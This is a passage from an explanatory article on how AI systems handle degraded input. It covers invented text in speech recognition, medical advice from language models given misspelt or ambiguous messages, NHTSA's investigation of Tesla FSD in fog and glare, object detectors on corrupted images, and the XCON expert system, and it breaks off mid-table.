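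A model that has learned to output no text when there is no speech may also omit real speech, and a low WER on audiobooks doesn't rule this out. Zolkepli therefore tested retrained versions of large-v3 on real clips without speech and on synthesised speech containing commonly invented phrases. The table compares two of these versions, which differ only in whether their training data included such synthesised phrases.

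| Version of large-v3 | Speechless clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Retrained mostly on blank clips | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Retrained with spoken phrases as well | 47.8% | 82.7% |

Adding the spoken phrases also reduced invented text in 31 of 33 such pairs, but not in this one. Zolkepli prefers the last version, although it still wrote words for nearly half of the clips without speech. Those clips were unusually hard because he had collected them from recordings on which a recogniser had failed. The gain in recovered phrases may be smaller for human voices, since the training and test phrases came from the same synthetic collection.

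### Newer recognisers and noisy speech

Models other than Whisper also invent text when a recording has no intelligible speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that the newer recognisers Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which general-purpose models were asked what the speaker said in a recording without intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about tuition fees, and Gemini-2.5-Flash produced one about a film.

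Transcribing speech over noise is a different problem, and Whisper was relatively good at it from the start. In 2022, Radford and colleagues compared it with 14 models trained mainly on audiobooks. Several of these did better on nearly clean speech, but Whisper made the fewest errors in loud pub noise. The researchers suspect this is partly because of its strong decoder. If so, the knowledge of likely word sequences that helps Whisper recover words hidden by noise also causes errors when there is no speech.

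Noise still causes many errors in current systems. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded 15 people reading sentences and simulated how they would sound from across a furnished room. The table gives the word error rate (WER) of the 15 leading open systems. Noise levels are given as the ratio of speech to noise in decibels. At 0 the two have equal energy, and at 10 the speech has ten times as much energy as the noise.

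| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Across a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Across a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Across a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The systems were within 1.6 points of each other on clean speech but almost 29 points apart in the strongest noise, so results on clean speech are little help in choosing a system for a noisy room. The most accurate system on clean speech may not even be the most accurate in noise. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), Gemini was the most accurate system at judging the sentiment of clearly spoken sentences. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, its accuracy fell by 10.2 points and it became less accurate than a combination of Whisper and a language model, which lost only 2.6 points.

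Brief noise between words can do more damage than constant distortion. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, into recordings without changing the words. Across seven current systems, the bursts raised the average word error rate (WER) on English conversations from 19.9% to 87.6%, while strong echo raised it to 31.9%. On English sentences read aloud, the bursts raised it only from 4.1% to 6.7%. On Japanese and Korean conversations, the character error rate rose to about 140%, which is possible only if the systems added a great deal of text. A few very long outputs can dominate such averages, so these figures don't describe a typical transcript.

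The loudness of the noise also doesn't reliably predict whether a particular transcript will fail. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) measured how clear a recording had to be for Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about sound, to keep its WER at 10% or below. The required clarity varied widely between recordings and between types of noise.

Removing noise from a recording before transcribing it can increase errors, as removing noise from images did for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026), background noise raised Whisper's word error rate on spoken commands only from 50.7% to 53.1%. A noise-removal program then improved the recordings' score for perceived sound quality but raised the word error rate to 64.7%.

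## Language models given misspelt and ambiguous text

People who type to a language model make spelling errors and write ambiguous requests. The model nearly always replies fluently in both cases, so the reader gets no sign that the wording affected the answer.

### What a typing error does to the input

Language models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens, using a fixed list of strings that were frequent in a large collection of text. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokeniser splits anything else into shorter pieces. For each token, the model then looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training.

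The table shows how a tokeniser might split the word "diabetes". The splits are illustrative, because every family of models has its own list of tokens.

| Text | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| diabetes | diabetes |
| diabtees | di + ab + te + es |
| diab etes | di + ab + et + es |
| DIABETES | DI + AB + ETES |

In the first row, the model receives one familiar token that it has learned to associate strongly with insulin and blood sugar. None of the four pieces in the second row has such associations, so the model has to work out the word from their combination and the rest of the sentence. It can often do this because its training text contained many misspellings. An extra space or capital letters can also break up a word this way, although a person reads "DIABETES" easily.

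### The same patient in different words

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether changes like these affect medical advice. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. Four models answered them: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion. The smaller Llama then extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a laboratory test.

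A program created the typing errors by inserting or replacing letters at 3% of the positions in the text. In one 30-word message about a rash, it altered four words, including "few", which became "feWw". Other versions had extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals or all lowercase letters. Llama also rewrote the messages to swap or remove the patient's gender, add colourful language ("Oh god") or make the patient sound uncertain.

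These models choose their words partly at random, so their advice can change even when the message stays the same. The researchers therefore repeated the original messages and subtracted this ordinary variation:

extra changes = P(answer to altered message ≠ first answer) − P(answer to repeated message ≠ first answer).

The table gives the results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above the ordinary variation. The third column covers only answers that changed from seeking care to staying at home. The last column covers only those changes where clinicians thought the patient needed care.

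| Alteration | Changed answers | Moved to home care | Wrongly moved to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Small letters only | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
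| Capitals only | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Published average | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Broken tokens can't explain the largest effect, since colourful language consists of ordinary words. Typing errors changed about as many answers as exclamation marks did, and their effect on home-care advice (1.0) was too small to distinguish from chance. The models may be reacting to tone, or to almost any change in the text. A neutral rewording of each message would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison was with exact repeats. Uncertain language also changes more than style, since a patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has given slightly weaker evidence of a rash.

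### Changed advice and wrong advice

A changed answer may be correct, because the first answer may have been wrong. To judge correctness, Gourabathina and colleagues compared the advice with clinicians' responses, which gave them reliable labels for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. The last column of the table uses only these labelled cases, so its values can exceed those in the third.

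The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. In the paper, that range covers answers that changed in either direction. The published average for answers that changed to home care is 4.6 percentage points.

The net rise in home-care advice was less than 4.6 points, because some answers moved the other way. The paper's definitions suggest that the second and third columns are both shares of all cases. If so, 2.8 of the 7.3 points were extra changes from home care to seeking care, and the net rise was only about 1.8 points. Averaging the nine rows gives 7.7 and 3.8 rather than the published 7.3 and 4.6, which would leave no net rise. For typing errors, about six of the seven points would be changes toward seeking care. The study is therefore good evidence that the advice is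 unstable, but weaker evidence that careless writing generally leads models to advise patients to stay at home.

Overall accuracy on these patient messages did not change, according to the paper, which is consistent with answers changing in both directions. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but wrongly telling a patient to stay at home is more serious because the patient may go without treatment. Four extra cases of the latter error per hundred patients would matter in a clinic.

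A second experiment used 1,333 cases, mostly in the style of medical examinations, and measured whether the models named the right disease. Here accuracy did fall, by about 7 points on average, both for written cases and for simulated patient-doctor conversations. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, and putting everything in lowercase lowered it by 6.3 to 7.7. Such similar drops are odd for such different changes, and it would be worth checking whether something in the procedure caused both.

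MIT News reports that in follow-up work the same kinds of change did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. This contrasts with the models' results on naming diseases. The contrast is weaker for patient messages, where the models' overall accuracy also changed little.

### Differences between groups of patients

The added typing errors and spaces were meant to imitate messages from patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and the added uncertain language was meant to imitate messages from patients with health anxiety. No patients from these groups wrote the messages, so the results show how models respond to the imitations.

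The comparison between women and men uses the gender recorded in each case. After the program inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Advice on whether to visit a clinician changed more often for women under most alterations, and more of the changes wrongly told them not to go. Advice on managing at home was often less stable for men, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

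Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed the gender markers, prompted each model to guess the patient's gender and grouped the cases by the guess. Even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the groups match the patients' actual gender poorly. Among the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed to be female. The guesses may partly reflect how serious a case sounds, so differences in severity could produce some of the gap between the groups.

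### Are newer models steadier?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, in 12 languages. Their program imitates human typing errors. For example, it replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged. The tasks included reading comprehension, school mathematics and translation.

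With one error per ten words, close to the rate in the message about the rash, the versions trained to follow instructions lost the following shares of their scores on clean text.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion weights) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

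Larger models were steadier in two of the three families. The effect also varied by language, with Qwen3's score falling by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. OLMo 2's English score fell by 3.0%, while Gemma 3's rose by 2.0%. Scores fell more on tasks that require several steps of reasoning than on simple classification.

These results suggest that a moderate number of typing errors in English now lowers average accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy can stay about the same even when individual answers change, as the patient messages showed, and the benchmark does not count those changes. The results also can't show how much models have improved since GPT-4, because Zhao and colleagues did not run the older models.

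The type of error also makes a large difference. When seven in ten words had an error, a Gemma 3 model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems if the errors resembled keyboard slips, but only 12.0% if they were unrelated to the keyboard layout. With errors in one word in ten, the scores were 53.8% and 46.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic slips do less harm because the training text contains similar ones. The medical study used random letter errors, so it may overstate the effect of real typing errors.

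### Misspelt questions about clear photographs

For models that answer questions about pictures, errors in the question can do far more harm than noise in the image. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, corrupted the two separately. They report performance stability, which is a relative change:

ΔP = (corrupted score − clean score) / clean score.

A ΔP of −50% therefore means that the score halved, not that it fell by 50 points. The table gives the results for LLaVA-OneVision with 8 billion weights, before any of the study's special training. The scores in brackets are calculated from its clean score of 37.2.

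| Severity | Noise in the image | Character errors in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9% (36.9) | −23.2% (28.6) |
| 3 | −2.8% (36.2) | −59.3% (15.1) |
| 5 | −5.5% (35.2) | −77.9% (8.2) |

The severity levels are not comparable between the text and image columns. At level 5, a person cannot read some of the questions but can still see many of the objects in the noisy image. Level 1 of the text column is more informative, because a person can still read most of the questions, such as "The elephnt is in ront of what?", yet the model lost almost a quarter of its score. One likely reason is that a short question has few redundant words. If the model misreads "front", it cannot tell from the photograph what the user wanted to know.

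A picture can help with other misspellings, as in the paper's example of "sknuks" typed next to a photograph of a skunk. To encourage models to combine the two sources, Ryan and colleagues added descriptions of the pictures to part of the training text. With descriptions for 25% of the training examples, the 4-billion-weight model's score rose by 9.2% under the strongest image noise, while with ordinary training it fell by 0.7%. These ΔP values need care because the model trained with descriptions had a clean score of only 28.6, compared with 33.3 for the ordinary version. Under that noise it scored about 31.2, still below the ordinary version's score of about 33.1. The model trained with descriptions also lost more under character errors, 65.7% on average compared with 53.5%.

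### Requests with two readings

A correctly spelt request can still be ambiguous. Suppose a patient writes, "I took two tablets yesterday and today. Is that too much?" The patient may have taken two tablets in total or four, two on each day. A model can ask which the patient meant, choose one reading without mentioning the other, or answer for both.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain. Depending on the model, only 0.2% to 4.9% of replies to the ambiguous questions included a request for clarification. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the questions, the highest rate fell to 2.4%.

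Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%), so its requests weren't a response to ambiguity. The prompt also discouraged asking by telling the models to answer directly. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels are not fully consistent. For GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, it labelled 99.5% as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a request for clarification and none as containing a refusal, but only 91.7% as containing nothing except an answer. The models probably still asked rarely, but differences of a few percentage points between them mean little.

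The paper's title refers to a second test, in which the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. Most of them flagged more than half of the ambiguous questions, but they also flagged many clear ones, so "knowing" overstates their ability. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, which gives an accuracy of 59% if the two groups count equally. By the same measure, the ten models ranged from 51% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would often ask unnecessarily.

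Su and Cardie suspect that training favours direct answers because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not separate replies that silently chose one reading from replies that covered several, counting both as answers. The newest of the ten main models, GPT-4.1, came out in 2025, so current systems may behave differently.

### Asking, choosing or covering both

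Asking is best when the readings lead to different advice and a mistake would be serious. If two tablets are safe and four are dangerous, a short question is worth the delay. Chow's rule for declining ambiguous images also applies here. If asking is a twentieth as bad as answering the wrong question, the model should ask whenever the more likely reading has a probability below 95%. But the models in Su and Cardie's test could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, so their estimates of that probability may be poor.

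Silently choosing one reading saves time and does no harm if both readings lead to the same advice. People do it too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in conversations about a building task, where a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to two things. People rarely asked about such phrases directly, while models sometimes did. If an unresolved phrase caused trouble, the partners had to clarify it later. Partners in such a task may notice the mistake as they keep building, but a patient who gets one reassuring reply may never learn that the model assumed the smaller dose.

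Answering for both readings avoids the extra exchange and leaves the choice to the user. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers, each with the interpretation it assumes, because answers that mix the readings tend to be wordy and leave the interpretations unstated. For the tablets, one sentence for a total of two and another for a total of four would be enough.

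The method becomes less practical as the number of readings grows. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test had 4.3 readings on average. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of these readings correctly when given each one as a separate, clear question without the Wikipedia passages. It got every reading right for only 21% of the original questions, so a reply that covered all the readings would usually have contained at least one wrong answer.

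## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in which the car could no longer see the road clearly. A driver in that situation has a few seconds to take over and may not know that anything is wrong, whereas someone using a language model can stop and check a doubtful answer.

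Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and obeys traffic signals, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. It uses only cameras to detect vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to recognise when the cameras have become unreliable and alert the driver.

### From four crashes to nine

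On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving driver assistance. The company began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

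When the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, according to the closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The number of vehicles grew because it now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the increase does not show that the problem spread. In the document that opened the analysis, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA added six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from owners, so the case depends on crash reports and information from Tesla.

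NHTSA must complete this step before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026), but it can close the case without a recall (Electrek, 2026).

NHTSA has since narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024, it asked whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. Since March 2026, it has asked whether the degradation detection system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. A system that drives badly in fog could still pass on this point if it detected the fog and alerted the driver early enough.

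### Missing warnings and late warnings

According to NHTSA, the system sometimes did not detect poor visibility, so the driver got no useful warning. At other times it warned the driver too late, immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with one or both of these failures, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In fog, a camera still produces a complete picture, but much of it is grey. An object detector that finds no car in the grey area gives the same output as it would for an empty road, which explains how a warning can be missing. The degradation detection system therefore has to distinguish an absent car from one hidden by the fog, much as a speech recogniser has to distinguish silence from speech it can't make out. How bad the picture looks is an unreliable clue, because it is a poor guide to how much a corruption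 harms a network.

A late warning can result from several short delays. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for each delay separately: from when the obscuring conditions come into view until the system recognises them, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when the system disengages. If recognition takes one second and the alert takes another half second, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 45 metres before the driver gets the alert.

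The driver then needs time to react and distance to brake. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 30 × 1.5 + 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 45 + 64 = 109 m.

The table shows what happens if the driver brakes for a stationary obstacle after different warning times. The warning time is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking.

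| Warning time | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| 2 s | 60 m | 26 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | 16 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | stops 11 m short |

With one second's warning, the car hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake. A driver who gets two seconds can reduce the speed by only about an eighth before impact. If the obstacle is another car moving at 20 m/s in the same direction, the driver has to slow by only 10 m/s, which requires a gap of about 22 metres, but one second's warning leaves only 10 metres.

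These figures assume a dry road and an attentive driver. Someone who needs three seconds to react travels 90 metres before braking and 154 metres before stopping. Some drivers are much less attentive. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that a congressman cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas.

Better object detection alone would not solve the problem in thick fog. If the fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a camera that detects every object the instant it appears still gives a driver travelling at 30 m/s only two seconds' warning. A useful system would warn the driver about the fog itself, before any obstacle is in view. Slowing down also works, since the same driver could stop from 20 m/s in 59 metres.

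### Why not warn more often?

A system that warns at the slightest haze would rarely miss dangerous conditions, but it would raise many false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90% of those minutes and wrongly warns in 1% of the other 99,900 gives 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. About eleven out of twelve alerts are then false, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

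A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less but is easier to miss when it is correct. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to respond. Those tests matter as much as the detector's accuracy, because a driver who is looking at the road, as FSD requires, may not notice a silent yellow message on a screen.

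False alarms are more serious when the car brakes by itself. In 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, which eventually covered 695,000 vehicles and closed on 2 July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), there were 300 reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said it closed the inquiry because reports had declined and the hazard was low, since the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough to cause a rear-end collision.

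Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Such updates may also make the system less likely to brake for real obstacles. In its July letter, NHTSA asked about every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and about any effect on missed detections. There is no public evidence that such a change contributed to the nine crashes.

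### What nine crashes can establish

NHTSA has not found a defect. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at night on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the visibility investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash doesn't yet belong in the count.

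Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the number of miles driven in fog and glare. Nine crashes in ten million such miles would be alarming, but nine in ten billion might compare well with human drivers. The number of vehicles can't replace the mileage, because the 3.2 million include every Tesla on which FSD has ever been active in the US, however little its owner used it.

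NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, starting from July 2024. These figures would make it possible to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for poor visibility, because the request does not divide the miles by weather. The data would also start after the fatal crash, although Tesla may have already supplied earlier figures.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) notes numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. The report on the fatal crash of November 2023 came seven months later.

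However, FSD may not have caused every crash in the count. The July letter includes any crash in poor visibility if FSD was active at any point in the 15 seconds before it, even if the driver had already taken over. Rain and darkness don't count as poor visibility if the wipers and headlights can deal with them.

Tesla estimated that its update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla has an interest in a favourable answer, so such a modest estimate is fairly good evidence that the update does not fully solve the problem. NHTSA was also concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla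 had deployed the update or to which cars.

NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for taking over. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. Tesla wrote in one that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA has not said whether any of the nine drivers had read such statements.

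### Object detectors on damaged pictures

Unlike the crash reports, controlled tests can compare the same scenes with and without image corruption. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues adapted ImageNet-C for object detectors, which have to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. *Corruption Benchmarking*, part of the documentation for the object-detection software library MMDetection, gives results for 12 detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more objects and places the boxes more accurately, and falls when it makes false detections.

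| Detector and underlying network | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 with deformable convolutions | 43.4 | 26.7 | 62% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, larger ResNeXt-101 with deformable convolutions | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |

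Corruption lowered the scores of all 12 networks by between 17 and 21 points. As on ImageNet-C, the better networks lost about as many points as the weaker ones, so they kept a larger share of their scores.

The underlying network mattered more than the method for drawing boxes. Cascade R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN with a ResNeXt-101 performed almost equally on clean pictures, but Faster R-CNN with the ResNeXt-101 scored 2.2 points higher on corrupted ones. Deformable convolutions, which let a network adjust the positions it samples in the picture for each part of a pattern, also helped.

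The corrupted scores are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they do not measure performance in fog alone. The benchmark's fog, like ImageNet-C's, also does not thicken with distance. The detectors date from 2019 or earlier, and none is Tesla's. The results make it plausible that a camera system would miss a vehicle in bad conditions, but they can't show how often FSD does.

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested adaptation on photographs of streets in real bad weather and at night, and the unadapted network did far worse at night than in fog. People also see worse at night, but headlights make darkness routine for drivers, and NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility largely leaves it out. A degradation detector built around the conditions that people find alarming could therefore miss some that are harder for the network.

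All these tests score detectors on single images. A car's cameras capture many frames per second, and the car can combine them, so a detector that misses a vehicle in half of the frames may still detect it in time. In steady fog or glare, however, a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame is likely to miss it in the next ones too.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla used cameras and radar together until mid-2021, when it began to move to cameras alone. This change led it to develop its degradation detection system.

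There are good reasons to rely on cameras. People drive mainly by sight, so road builders design signs, signals and lane markings to be seen, and radar can't read them. A single type of sensor is also cheaper to install in millions of cars, and the software doesn't have to decide which reading to use when two sensors conflict. Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and argues that this experience lets FSD react safely to even the rarest situations. More examples help a network use faint information in an image, but they can't restore information that fog has removed.

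To handle glare, Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting, which it described in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings, which can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. That could well help in low sun, unless the light is so strong that the sensor reaches its maximum reading. The technique is less promising for fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

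The case for radar is strongest in glare, fog and dust. Its radio waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little loss, and low sun does not affect them. Radar also directly measures the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and gives a much finer picture than ordinary radar. But fog and dust scatter laser light too, so lidar is a less complete remedy.

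A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. If cameras miss 10% of the cars ahead in fog and radar independently misses 10%, both miss the same car only 1% of the time. If the same cars are difficult for both, they could miss as many as 10% together. Disagreement between the sensors is also useful, because a radar echo where the camera shows an empty road suggests that the camera has a problem. If no sensor detects a car, neither a learned driving program nor a planner with hand-written rules can brake for it.

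Adding radar can cause more false alarms, because bridges and metal signs can return strong echoes. If each of two sensors falsely detects an obstacle once in 1,000 miles, a car that brakes for either will brake needlessly about twice as often as a car with one sensor. Braking only when both detect an obstacle avoids this but loses most of the added protection in fog. The sensors therefore have to be chosen together with the software that combines their data.

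People inside Tesla seem to have taken the case for radar seriously. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, reports that engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk reportedly conceded later, in private messages, that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. This account is third-hand, so it deserves less weight than NHTSA's documents.

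Tesla's answer to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included more direct evidence, a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the document describes measured failures, one engineer's opinion or a problem Tesla later fixed.

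Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the request that could do most to settle the argument about sensors. In it, NHTSA asks how far away each version of the hardware since 2020, when Tesla still used radar, can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The public may not see the answer. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its whole response to an earlier follow-up in this case, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version is available.

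## Hand-written rules: computer orders, DNA sequences and driving

Developers could write separate rules for fog, glare and dust instead of training a network to cope with them. A hand-written rule is an explicit instruction or threshold set by a person, such as "if the wipers are running, double the distance to the car ahead". One such rule is easy to write and check, but problems arise when there are thousands, as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) found with a program that configured computer orders.

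### XCON and its 6,200 rules

In the 1980s, DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of processors, drives, cabinets and cables. XCON, first called R1, took a customer's requirements and worked out a complete specification. It was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules.

XCON was a success by most measures. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task, according to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. Very few rule-based expert systems had ever entered operation, according to *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987), which describes the telescope's program as one of them.

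XCON had 772 rules in 1980. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

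In *Rule-Based Training of Neural Networks* (1991), Kwasny and Faisal give a slightly lower estimate of 40% a year for XCON and XSEL, a companion program for salespeople. They take the figure from Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989) and name new products as the main reason for the changes. Neither percentage separates small edits, such as a new number in a condition, from complete rewrites.

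Any kind of program would have needed much of this work, because the products kept changing. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed almost as fast. They considered the timing a bigger problem than the amount, because the program's maintainers could not choose when a new product came out.

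XCON is therefore evidence about changing conditions, not noise. Its input was a list of parts and requirements, with nothing like blur or static.

### How a new rule can disable an old one

Each XCON rule had conditions and actions. When the facts in the program's memory met all the conditions, the rule could fire, meaning that the program carried out the actions and changed those facts. The University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives a made-up rule in XCON's style. If the current goal is to assign a power supply, and the cabinet needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of free space, the rule installs a supply and subtracts 7 from the free space. Its other two actions, deleting the current goal and setting a new one to assign a power cord, only control what the program does next.

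Suppose an engineer adds a rule for a backup battery to a simplified version of that rule.

| | Conditions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
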